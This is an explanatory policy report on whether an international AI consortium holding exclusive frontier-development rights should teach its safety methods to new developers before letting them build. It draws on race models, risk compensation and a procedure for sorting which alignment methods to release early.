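# Sharing AI safety methods with new developers before allowing them to build frontier systems

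## The proposal and the situation it assumes

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would give one international body the sole right to build the most capable systems. If that right ever ends, companies and governments outside the body will want to build such systems, and someone will have to decide what they receive and in what order. One option is to first teach outside developers the body's methods for keeping AI systems under control, and to let them build only after they show they can apply those methods.

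The permission covers frontier systems, which are AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Nobody can reliably tell in advance how capable a system will be, so the proposals mostly regulate the amount of computation used to train it. They measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips carry out, and set a limit that outsiders may not exceed.

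In this report, "the consortium" means the international body. The closed phase is the period when only the consortium may develop frontier systems. The opening is the end of that exclusivity, either at once or in steps. Capability rights are legal permission to train or run AI systems above a set capability level. A safety transfer gives outside developers alignment methods, evaluation tools, security practices and incident records. A recipient is a developer, or its government, that receives a safety transfer.

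No such consortium exists as of December 2026, and governments have only got as far as discussing oversight. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. A body that tests other developers' systems would have far less power than a consortium with the sole right to build them.

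### Why one developer, and for how long

The main argument for a single developer is that competition favours less safe designs, because safer ones can be slower to build and less attractive to customers. Some AI researchers call this disadvantage the safety tax. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, make this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. They add that auditing a finished system is too late if the system can become dangerous during training. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, apply similar reasoning to states and propose that the United States and China back one laboratory instead of racing each other.

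*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working draft from the research group Forethought, argues that a monopoly matters largely because it gives the developer time. A developer with no close rival could slow down, or stop for a few months, when AI systems begin to speed up AI research. It could also more easily protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which would give anyone who copied them the model itself.

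Forethought also acknowledges drawbacks to centralising development, including abuse of concentrated power, less innovation and slow bureaucracy. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one closed centre.

Those costs are one reason to expect the ban to end. Members may decide that the consortium has learned enough, or that they no longer trust it with so much power. The ban may also stop working. A limit on training computation keeps outsiders from the frontier only while getting there takes more computation than the limit allows, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less. Chips are also getting cheaper. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, which might keep the ban effective but would bring more and more ordinary computing under it.

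A consortium that chooses when to lift its ban can teach new developers its safety methods before permitting them to build frontier systems. If the ban is already failing, some of those developers may have started building before the consortium has taught them anything.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy and colleagues call their proposed institution MAGIC and give it four characteristics. It would be exclusive, the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. It would be safety-focused. Its researchers would first build provably safe models that match existing ones (GPT-4 was the example in 2023) and would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded. It would be secure, with sensitive systems disconnected from outside networks, background checks on staff, and compartmentalized research teams. And it would be collective, with a treaty open to all nations and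 benefits for every signatory.

Signatory states would enforce the exclusivity through a moratorium on outside training runs above a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. They would require cloud-computing providers, which already track the size of their customers' runs, to refuse any run above the threshold. Later they would use a directory to monitor advanced AI chips, and restrict exports of the chips and the equipment used to make them. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would continue as before.

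The paper proposes sharing scientific results, such as new medical treatments, with all members after a safety check. MAGIC would withhold research on AI itself until it had vetted the work, even from researchers from signatory countries, because safety research can also advance capabilities. For example, MAGIC's safety researchers might try to reduce its dependence on opaque models by getting the same ability out of a smaller one. An outsider who learned the technique could apply it to the largest model available and end up with a much more capable system.

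The staff rules also suit a consortium that intends to stay closed. Scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements enforced by the threat of imprisonment, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar AI projects after they left. If the consortium later wanted its staff to train newcomers, it would have to rewrite these rules.

The paper gives no date or condition for ending the moratorium. It also does not address political feasibility or detailed enforcement rules. Hausenloy and colleagues present MAGIC as one of several possible scenarios.

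Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, adds a second, lower threshold. Only MAGIC may build above the higher threshold. A company may build between the two if it gives a regulator affirmative evidence that the risk of extinction is acceptably low. MAGIC does not regulate development below the lower threshold. MAGIC would revise the thresholds as the technology changed. Miotti is mostly concerned with techniques that get more out of the same computing power, which would lead it to lower the thresholds. If MAGIC raised the higher threshold, however, companies could build above the old limit under the same burden of proof. This would amount to opening frontier development in steps, although Miotti does not describe it this way.

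### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's draft models the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite system. Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Other countries and large companies could buy in later. China would be invited to join, but not as a founder.

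Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% between them. The draft reserves another 10% for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23% to later members, though companies would get no votes. Most questions need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, which include releasing model weights, passing intellectual property to private companies and amending the treaty, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. An opening would almost certainly involve at least one of these decisions, so the United States could block it alone. The founders together would hold 67% of the votes, just enough to approve an opening without any votes from the countries most likely to be recipients.

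Members would agree not to train models above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project. This is a thousand times the limit MAGIC suggested in 2023, which suggests that such limits become outdated quickly. A member could exceed the limit if the project approved and overseers could verify that the new model was not gaining any meaningful ability to automate AI research. Non-members that respected the limit and refrained from aggression against members would be "in good standing" and receive a share of the profits and restricted access to the project's models. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

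Unlike the MAGIC paper, the draft treaty sets a date for review. It is an interim arrangement, and its members must agree on definitive arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The treaty doesn't specify what those arrangements should contain, so exclusivity could end then or continue.

The idea for the provisional treaty comes from the original Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts Intelsat's history. The interim agreements of 1964 gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and ruled out regional satellite systems. The definitive agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American share at 40% and included a procedure for setting up separate systems. Domestic systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat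 became a private company in 2001.

Under the interim agreements, members had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, so for about nine years they had the knowledge to build a regional rival but no agreed route to doing so. Sharing safety methods with new AI developers before allowing them to build frontier systems would follow roughly the same order. The parallel is loose, since Intelsat's members received knowledge of how to build satellites, and a rival satellite system threatened Intelsat's revenue more than anyone's safety.

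The draft's author supports the plan only tentatively. The author reports in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that they have become more hesitant about any such project, partly because they now give more weight to the chance that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

### What would change hands

A safety transfer would carry four kinds of knowledge:

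- Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. One common method trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, so that it learns to give the kind of answer that people rate highly.
- Evaluation tools are tests of what a system can do and how it behaves. A dangerous-capability evaluation, as Miotti describes it, shows whether a model can carry out a dangerous activity in a specific scenario. Helping to develop a biological weapon would be an example.
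- Security practices protect models against theft and against seizure by insiders. Forethought would encrypt the project's model weights and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.
- Incident records are accounts of failures, misuse and attacks. The AI developer Anthropic published one about a cyber-espionage campaign that attackers orchestrated with AI, and Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, point to it as evidence of how far such attacks have come.

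Much of this knowledge is dual-use to varying degrees, meaning it can be used both to reduce a danger and to create or enlarge one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* identifies protocols and verification mechanisms (ways for one party to check what another is doing with AI) as areas that may suit cooperation between rivals particularly well. An alignment method that also makes a model more useful is a harder case.

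### The sequence and its alternatives

In order, the steps would be these:

1. During the closed phase, only the consortium builds frontier systems. It accumulates methods, tests, security practices and incident records as it works.
2. The safety transfer begins while the ban on outside frontier development still holds. Recipients can practise on systems below the limit.
3. Each recipient then faces a readiness test: it must produce set evidence before it gets any capability rights.
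4. Recipients that pass receive capability rights, perhaps up to a modest level at first and a higher one later.

If the consortium shared its safety methods and allowed new developers to build frontier systems on the same day, a developer that spent six months learning the methods before building would fall six months behind one that skipped them. The consortium would also lose the readiness test, its main means of making developers learn the methods.

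If the consortium kept both its safety methods and its monopoly, outsiders would have little use for frontier safety knowledge while the ban held, but they would lack it if the ban failed. If the monopoly ended but the methods stayed secret, newcomers would have to rediscover them while building frontier systems, probably repeating some of the consortium's accidents. Teaching newcomers the methods before allowing them to build frontier systems is meant to avoid both outcomes. This is an example of differential technology development, which means influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones.

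The sequence assumes that the ban will hold throughout the transfer, when recipients know more than before and have more reason to start early. It also assumes that the consortium will be willing to give up its position and will have learned something it can teach and test. In 2023, Miotti wrote that AI experts did not know how to show affirmatively that an advanced system is safe. If that is still true when the closed phase ends, a readiness test could check little more than a recipient's diligence.

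None of the published proposals discussed here sets out these four steps in this order. MAGIC has a closed phase and a vetting rule, but no provision for ending that phase. Miotti comes close to a readiness test and offers technical expertise to states that join, but as an inducement to sign the treaty rather than as a stage before building. Forethought's draft includes a review date and a procedure for approving outside training, but no teaching before either. *A Narrow Path* has three phases, the first of which should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, but the phases set the order for establishing institutions, not for sharing knowledge. Abecassis and colleagues go furthest on sharing, since members of their partnership of mid-sized powers could regularly exchange research findings. However, the partnership would work alongside American and Chinese developers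 and would claim no exclusive right that it could later open to others.

The closed phase, the computing limits, the burden of proof on developers, and the interim treaty all come from published documents. Placing a safety transfer between the closed phase and permission to build frontier systems is an inference, and so is most of what follows about how a consortium should carry one out. These inferences draw on published evidence from formal models of technology races, Cold War transfers of nuclear safety devices, and the practice of AI developers and governments in 2025 and 2026. All of this evidence is indirect because, as Abecassis and colleagues note, multinational frontier AI development has no direct precedent.

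## When earlier safety knowledge lowers risk, and when it raises it

Teaching new developers safety methods before allowing them to build frontier systems makes sense only if learning the methods early lowers the risk of disaster. It often does, but a developer that learns to make a dangerous system somewhat safer may then build one it would otherwise have avoided, and the outcome can be worse than if it had learned nothing.

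### Putting protective technologies first

The term differential technology development goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002) slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He doubted that governments could prevent every breach of a ban on a commercially attractive technology, and thought that with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. He thought governments might have more influence over how fast technologies arrive and in what order. For nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers acquired offensive capabilities, because a secret that many parties share is extremely hard to contain.

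Allowing new developers to build frontier systems would be a moment of this kind, and it would be hard to reverse. A consortium depends on the sort of ban that Bostrom distrusted, but the ban has to hold only until the new developers have learned the safety methods.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, developed the idea for research funders and regulators. They name three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

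- Safety technologies make a dangerous technology less likely to cause harm. Alignment methods belong here.
- Defensive technologies protect people from a dangerous technology without changing it. A tool that repairs software flaws before AI-assisted attackers can exploit them would be an example.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less danger, as low-emission energy does for fossil fuels. A narrow system for reading medical scans could be a substitute for a general system that can do the same job and much else.

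A safety technology operates inside the dangerous system and so makes that system more attractive to build, while a substitute makes it less attractive. The distinction matters for a safety transfer because most of what a consortium can teach about alignment is safety technology.

Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach is useful in practice only if someone can foresee or identify a technology's effects and someone can change when it arrives relative to other technologies. They judge that both are sometimes possible. Their preprint, as quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post on safety technologies, adds that delay may be difficult unless one developer or a few coordinating ones lead the field, and that international organisations may have the most leverage over technologies that affect global power. A consortium with a working ban would therefore be unusually well placed to control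 timing, though its monopoly would not help it much in foreseeing a technology's effects.

The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* by Sandbrink et al. (2024), keeps the three kinds of technology and both conditions under a new name.

### Deciding what counts as protective

The physicist Michael Nielsen questions whether the category is well enough defined to guide decisions. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he reports that well-informed people often disagree about a technology, some calling it "obviously" defensive and others "obviously" offensive. A nuclear second-strike force can devastate another country, but its purpose is to deter anyone from striking first. A vaccine protects people, but a government developing biological weapons might want one for its own soldiers. Some people see geoengineering as a remedy for climate change, while Bostrom has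 listed forms of it among the technologies to avoid.

Opinions about which technologies are protective also change. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help the world manage nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective. Nielsen and others have also argued that some alignment research has plausibly sped up the arrival of superintelligence.

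Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield is the example closest to a safety transfer. Although the shield looks purely defensive, many analysts objected that a country protected by one would have less to fear from retaliation and might become more willing to strike first. No technical inspection could settle this objection, because it concerns how the country would act once it had the shield.

Nielsen thinks some cases are easier to judge. Flame-retardant building materials and improvements in aircraft safety clearly reduce risk. Long-run predictions about new technologies are harder, and for these Nielsen recommends regular re-evaluation by independent and varied sources. A consortium seems to need the same. It could not classify its methods as safe or unsafe once and rely on the result for a decade, because the effect of sharing a method depends on what recipients can build and how badly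 they want to build it.

### A constructed example

In an invented example, a developer can build either a modest AI system with a 1% chance of causing a disaster or a powerful one with a 20% chance. A disaster would cost the developer 100, and the powerful system would earn 15 more than the modest one.

The modest system has an expected loss of 1 (1% of 100). The powerful system has an expected loss of 20, which exceeds the extra 15 and leaves the developer at −5. The developer therefore builds the modest system, and the chance of disaster is 1%.

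Now the consortium shares a method that halves the powerful system's risk. The expected loss falls to 10, so if the method costs nothing to adopt, the powerful system is worth 15 − 10 = 5. The developer switches to the powerful system, and the chance of disaster rises from 1% to 10%.

| Chance of disaster from the powerful system | Value of the powerful system | Value of the modest system | System the developer builds | Resulting chance of disaster |
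|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5 | −1 | Modest | 1% |
| 17% | −2 | −1 | Modest | 1% |
| 10% | 5 | −1 | Powerful | 10% |
| 0.5% | 14.5 | −1 | Powerful | 0.5% |

The developer switches to the powerful system once its risk drops below 16%, but switching lowers the total risk only if the powerful system's risk is below 1%. An improvement that brings that risk to between 1% and 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely, while one that leaves it above 16% changes nothing.

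This is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because each one has become less dangerous. Some Cold War officials similarly feared that safer warheads would encourage other countries to adopt riskier nuclear postures.

A developer that bore all the costs of a disaster could reasonably accept a higher chance of one in exchange for a larger reward. But a frontier AI disaster would probably harm many other people. If it costs them 1,000, the switch adds 90 to their expected losses while improving the developer's position by 6. Nielsen makes the related point that markets produce safe products when customers bear an obvious and immediate risk, as with airliners, but do much worse when the harm falls on third parties.

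### A race between two states

The developer in this example has no rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studies two states racing to be the first to use a risky technology that would give the winner a decisive military or political advantage. The draft is preliminary, and its results are best read as a guide to how incentives interact.

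Each state has a level of knowledge about the technology, from 1 to 3. The race then proceeds in rounds:

1. Both states see their own knowledge level and their rival's.
2. Each chooses, at the same time, whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys can pick any version of the technology up to its own knowledge level, and higher versions are more capable.
3. The state with the more capable version gets the first attempt, and chance decides if the versions match. The attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. If it fails harmlessly, the other state's attempt counts.
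4. If nobody has won and there has been no disaster, each state has a fixed chance of moving up one knowledge level before the next round.

A state at level 2 can deploy the level 2 version, which it has only just learned to build, or the level 1 version, which it understands better. The level 2 version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. Stafford and colleagues call this the safety-performance tradeoff. A state has good reason to wait until level 3, when it has mastered the technology and can deploy it without any danger. But if it waits, its rival may win first or cause a disaster that harms both.

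The winner receives 0. A disaster gives each state −1. The loser receives −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two states, a number between 0 and 1. Losing is therefore better than a disaster, but only slightly better when enmity is high.

Safety knowledge lowers the full-deployment risk, which is the chance of disaster when a state deploys the most capable version it can build. The direct effect is that a disaster becomes less likely if both states carry on as before. But the lower risk also gives them less reason to wait or to choose a safer version, an effect called risk compensation, so the total risk of disaster can rise or fall.

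Stafford and colleagues plot this for a race in which one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, with enmity at 0.3. They report how the states behave at each level of full-deployment risk. The overall risks in the last column come from solving the model with the chart's settings.

| Full-deployment risk | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 20% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the safer version | About 4% |
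| About 17% to 20% | The leader deploys the safer version and the laggard waits; if they tie, both deploy the most capable version | 9% to 10% |
| Below about 17% | Both deploy the most capable version they can at every stage | From 18% down to about 5% |

In these settings, the safer version carries a 5% risk per attempt. Each round, each state has a 25% chance of learning enough to move up a level. The level 1 version fails harmlessly 50% of the time, and the level 2 version does so 5% of the time.

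A safety method that cut the full-deployment risk from 21% to 16% would raise the overall risk from about 4% to about 17%. Further improvements would lower the overall risk again, but even at a full-deployment risk of 5%, the lowest on the chart, the race would be slightly more dangerous than before anyone shared safety methods.

The model can have several equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which neither state gains by changing its own. Stafford and colleagues always use the one with the least risk, so their results assume that the states coordinate on the safest behaviour available. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a similar sudden change in risk must occur when two states are level with each other. The change still occurs when they add more states, when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, and when no level of knowledge is perfectly safe.

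### Why safety knowledge helps more when enmity is high

In this model, safety methods do more good among bitter rivals than among cautious developers, even though cautious developers will take them seriously. Bitter rivals are already deploying the most capable versions they have, so they have little room to offset a safety improvement by deploying something more capable. The improvement therefore mostly has its direct effect, which is to make their systems safer.

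Raising enmity from 0.3 to 0.6 and leaving the other settings alone shows how much difference this makes. The states now deploy their most capable versions at every stage whenever the full-deployment risk is below about 31%, up from 17%. Suppose that risk is 25% and a shared method cuts it to 15%:

| Enmity | Overall risk before sharing | Overall risk after sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 4% | About 16% |
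| 0.6 | About 27% | About 16% |

Both pairs of states end up in the same position. The hostile pair, which was already reckless, becomes safer, while the less hostile pair stops holding back.

The same happens in the two-system example if losing to a rival would be so bad that the powerful system is worth an extra 25 instead of 15. The developer then builds it even at a 20% risk, so halving the risk lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%.

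Stafford and colleagues find that more enmity never lowers the overall risk and often raises it. However, a safety advance has to be larger to help developers on fairly good terms than to help hostile ones. That is awkward for a consortium, which would probably prefer to teach friendly countries first and could more easily check how they used the knowledge. It could reasonably share partial methods with a developer that was going to build a dangerous system regardless, but it should consider waiting for better methods before teaching a cautious one.

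Stafford and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers should sometimes delay sharing safety results until the work can reduce the risk substantially. They also suggest making a less powerful version safer, so that states will use it instead of the more dangerous one. In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, this would use a safety technology to promote a substitute. In the constructed example, however, making the modest system perfectly safe would add only 1 to its value, which is not enough to outweigh a powerful system worth 5, so the modest system would also have to become more useful.

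### Does risk compensation usually win?

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore a related model by Trager, Bova and colleagues. It starts from a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government, yet several years later the systems companies deploy are as risky as before.

Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Robert Trager, explains that the companies used the breakthrough to build more powerful systems. It notes that in most areas of life such risk compensation only reduces the benefit of a safety measure, as with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, but competition makes the effect stronger. The group considers a net increase in risk possible in the model but highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular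 mathematical rule for who wins.

That result is much more reassuring than the one in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The difference may be partly due to how much a developer can gain from additional power in each model. In a simple made-up example, a developer can choose any level of power *c*. The chance of disaster is *kc*², where a better safety method means a smaller *k*, and a disaster causes a loss of *D*.

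- If each extra unit of power is worth the same amount *b*, the developer stops at *c* = *b*/(2*kD*). The chance of disaster is then *b*²/(4*kD*²), so halving *k* doubles it.
- If each doubling of power is worth the same amount, the developer settles on a level of risk that doesn't depend on *k* at all. It turns the whole safety improvement into power.
- If the developer is already at the limit of what it can build, *c* cannot rise, and halving *k* halves the risk.

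Modeling Cooperation calls the limit in the last case the performance boundary. Companies with little concern for safety might already operate there, so safety improvements may be most useful to them. But if a safety method also helps researchers build more capable systems, the boundary moves and the developer gets some room to compensate.

A consortium would therefore want to know what is stopping a recipient from building a more powerful system. If the recipient lacks chips or skilled staff, safety knowledge is fairly unlikely to make it take more risk. If it has the means but is afraid to build, partial reassurance could be dangerous.

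Other recent theory gives some support to the concern. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the danger of a disaster. The firms can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low, but not when it is high, so making the technology safer could remove a reason to stop. All of this is theory, and nobody has measured how AI developers respond to a shared safety method.

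### Which developers to teach first

When frontier development first opens to new developers, they all start behind the consortium. Stafford and colleagues find that a developer that is behind can be more dangerous than one that is level with its rival. They compare it to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting corners, whereas a runner who is hopelessly behind gives up.

The gap is more dangerous than a tie only when enmity is high and the laggard's less advanced technology has a decent chance of working. The laggard then deploys the best version it has, despite barely understanding it. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger increases as it catches up.

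Some experimental evidence supports the worry that developers who fall behind will take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, with three levels of maximum risk. In exploratory analyses, participants who fell behind made more unsafe choices, and those who were ahead made fewer. These results are weak evidence of how governments would behave with far more at stake.

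Sharing safety methods with developers that are behind could lower or raise risk. It could give a capable newcomer a safer way to reach the performance it was going to pursue anyway. It could also give a developer that had no realistic chance of competing just enough ability to try by taking risks. This second possibility is a reason to be careful about sharing safety methods that also improve capability.

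Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race in which each state divides its effort between safety and performance. Each unit of effort a state spends on safety reduces its performance by the same amount. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, but luck also matters. They define the decisiveness of the race as how much a small lead improves a state's chances of winning.

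In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, the loser's safety choices matter too, as they would if a lagging state ran dangerous tests of its own. The more the loser contributes to the risk, the less both states invest in safety, because each state bears the full performance loss from its own caution while its rival gets part of the benefit.

The effect is large when enmity is high. In the model, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's multiply their safety investment by 1 − η(1 − γ), where η is enmity and γ is the winner's share of responsibility for safety. If safety depends only on the winner, γ is 1 and investment is unchanged. If it depends equally on the winner and loser, and enmity is 0.9, both states invest 55% as much as before, unless they were already at the maximum.

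In a forum summary of the work, Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively conclude that if losers can cause disasters, policymakers should concentrate on highly capable developers and give them incentives not to neglect safety, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. Focusing on the leader makes sense because it is the most likely to deploy the technology, and the presence of other risky developers has weakened its incentive to be careful. The published article does not repeat this advice. It suggests that agreements to share technology or provide transfers could help identify laggards with little capability and persuade them not to race.

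During the closed phase, the leader is the consortium, which already has the knowledge. After the opening, the advice would apply to whoever was ahead. A consortium might therefore teach the most capable recipients first and ask them to report their own safety discoveries in return, since it could fall behind on some methods. Less capable countries might do better to stay out of the race in exchange for a share of the benefits. Both suggestions are inferences from the models, and the first carries some risk because it could reassure a capable developer that has been holding back.

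Teaching also shows recipients roughly how far ahead the consortium is. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this kind of knowledge usually makes a race safer, because states that learn they are far behind compete less. It can do the opposite in a highly decisive race, where a small lead matters a lot, because states that learn they are close have a strong incentive to cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. A consortium that waited until frontier AI was well understood might therefore have better methods to teach, but it would be teaching them when a small lead mattered more.

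### What withholding permission changes

Capability rights remove the dangerous option from the constructed example. While the ban holds, the consortium can share the method that halves the powerful system's risk, and the developer will still build the modest system because it isn't allowed to build the powerful one. The chance of disaster stays at 1%. If the method also halves the modest system's risk, the chance falls to 0.5%, and the developer cannot offset that reduction by building something more powerful.

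This works only if the developer obeys the ban. At a 20% risk, the developer did not want to build the powerful system, so it had no reason to break the ban. Once safety knowledge lowers the risk to 10%, breaking the ban would improve the developer's position by 6, and the consortium needs an expected penalty of more than 6 to deter it. Enforcement therefore has to be stronger during the transfer than it was earlier in the closed phase.

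Once the developer receives permission to build the powerful system, it faces the original choice again. If that system still carries a 10% risk, the developer switches to it, and the closed phase has only postponed the increase in risk. The chance of disaster rises quickly with more developers. If ten each run an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is about 65%, compared with about 10% if they all build modest systems.

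Most directly, the consortium can use the delay to keep improving the method, withholding permission for the powerful system until its risk is below 1%. Cutting that risk to 0.5% would lower the total risk even though the developer switches to that system.

If the consortium can't get the risk below 10%, it can grant rights for the modest system alone. It can also change the developer's incentives. A liability rule that raised the developer's loss from a disaster from 100 to more than about 167 would make the modest system the better choice again. Reducing the extra reward for the powerful system from 15 to less than 9 would do the same. The consortium might achieve this by sharing the profits from its own systems with developers that build only the modest system. Forethought's draft already offers such a share to countries that respect its computing limit. The payments would have to continue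 after the opening, because developers could then lawfully choose the powerful system.

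## Choosing which alignment methods to release early

Some alignment methods also make AI systems more capable, so new developers could use them to get closer to the frontier while they are still barred from building frontier systems. A consortium cannot take back a method once it has taught it, so it has to decide which methods to release early, who should get them, and which to keep until the ban ends.

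Capability spillover is the gain in an AI system's general ability that comes from a safety method. It is a particular problem for a ban that relies on a computing limit. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, and the consortium publishes a safety method that achieves the same capability with a quarter of the computation. A developer that obeys the limit can now build a system that would previously have taken 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To prevent this, the consortium would have to lower the limit to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and developers working lawfully just below the old limit would have to stop.

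### Four risks of sharing safety research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues identify four risks in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which considers what countries such as the United States and China could safely work on together:

- Advancing the global frontier. Safety research might make the most capable systems more capable still, either because safety and capability improve together or because a safer system is easier to deploy.
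- Advancing a rival in particular. A country that leads in AI might help a rival catch up, through the results of the research or through the knowledge and equipment that the rival gets along the way.
- Exposing sensitive information. To estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure, for example, researchers might need to know that infrastructure in detail.
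- Giving a partner the chance to do harm. A partner could hide a backdoor (a secret means of access or control) in shared software, or misuse computing power that others had provided for safety research.

Bucknall and colleagues don't claim the list is complete, and they leave the benefits of cooperation for others to assess. Their framework therefore helps readers judge how dangerous sharing something would be, but not whether the benefits justify the danger.

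The risks look somewhat different when a consortium shares finished methods. During the closed phase, the consortium has the most advanced systems and already uses the methods it might share, so sharing them mostly helps recipients catch up. The danger of advancing the frontier returns when recipients can lawfully build frontier systems that combine the consortium's methods with their own ideas.

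The opportunity for harm depends on how the methods are shared. A recipient that gets only documents can't put a backdoor in the consortium's systems, but a recipient that runs the consortium's code has to trust that the consortium hasn't put a backdoor in it.

### How four areas of research compare

Bucknall and colleagues apply the framework to verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They judge verification and protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on, though they don't advise against cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations.

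In verification, one party might check another's claim about how much computation it used for a training run. Confirming the claim is unlikely to make anyone's AI more capable. The parties can also agree in advance on what inspectors may learn. The Open Skies Treaty did this for military observation flights by allowing only certified sensors with a set resolution. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security systems, and a state that helped design the checking equipment might build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying people who find flaws in them.

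Protocols are written procedures and standards. They are good candidates for early release because they mostly record what all parties already know, so nobody has to reveal a secret or give others access to an AI system. The main danger is that states and companies will use standard-setting to favour their own industries, as they have often done.

Infrastructure, such as shared computing clusters and software for running experiments, is riskier because it has so many uses. A cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train dangerous systems, and a partner could tamper with shared software. However, a rival would struggle to gain a large advantage unnoticed on a system that everyone uses, and some testing software carries little risk.

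Evaluations rarely improve a system directly, but testers look for ways to draw out its best performance, and developers can use the same techniques. Tests of dangerous abilities may also require secret knowledge about weapons or access to the models.

None of these areas specifically covers alignment methods. Bucknall and colleagues mention training on human feedback only in passing, once as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance. But their reasoning extends fairly naturally to alignment. Sharing seems safest when it confirms or records what people already know, and riskier when it gives them a general-purpose tool or a way to improve a model's performance.

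The framework lists only reasons for caution, so it also helps to ask whether developers have a common interest in a method. Competing aircraft manufacturers share accident information because a crash can damage confidence in all of them. Similarly, filters that remove child sexual abuse material from training data are easy to share, and no legitimate developer benefits from keeping the material. But a common interest isn't enough on its own, because every developer would also like its models to follow instructions more reliably, partly for safety and partly because such models sell better.

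### A sorting procedure

A consortium could turn this into a procedure with five steps:

1. Divide the method into parts. A general idea, a detailed recipe, a dataset and a trained model can carry very different risks.
2. Find out what recipients already have. If a part is public, or a competent team could reproduce it in a few months, withholding it achieves little.
3. Measure the capability spillover.
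4. Check whether the part would reveal sensitive information or help someone cause harm, for example by removing a model's safeguards.
5. Compare these dangers with what recipients would lose by not having the part, and assign it to a group.

The groups would be "publish", "share with vetted recipients" and "hold until opening". Publishing suits parts that are already widely known or that pose little danger whoever has them. Vetting suits parts whose danger depends mainly on who has them, such as a tool that both a responsible developer and a terrorist would use to find dangerous text. Vetting does much less to limit capability spillover, because well-meaning recipients also become more capable. The consortium would therefore usually hold parts with large spillover until the opening.

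The consortium can move a part from a restrictive group to a more open one but not back again, which is a reason to start cautiously. However, recipients can't practise with a method they don't have, and a readiness test can't measure how well they use it. If the consortium held back most of what it knew, the safety transfer would have little purpose.

Sharing with vetted recipients also becomes less secure as their number grows. If each recipient has an independent 5% chance of leaking a method in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 23% with five recipients and 64% with twenty. The consortium should probably share with this group only methods it could tolerate becoming public eventually, or give the group remote access to tools that stay on the consortium's own computers.

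The procedure doesn't deal with risk compensation, which can occur even when a method has no spillover. The ban has to prevent it during the transfer.

### Measuring capability spillover

The most direct way to measure a safety method's effect on general ability is to train two models that differ only in that method and compare their test scores. This is expensive if the method applies from the start of training, and results from small models may not hold for frontier ones. Only the consortium may train frontier systems, so it is best placed to run the comparison at full scale.

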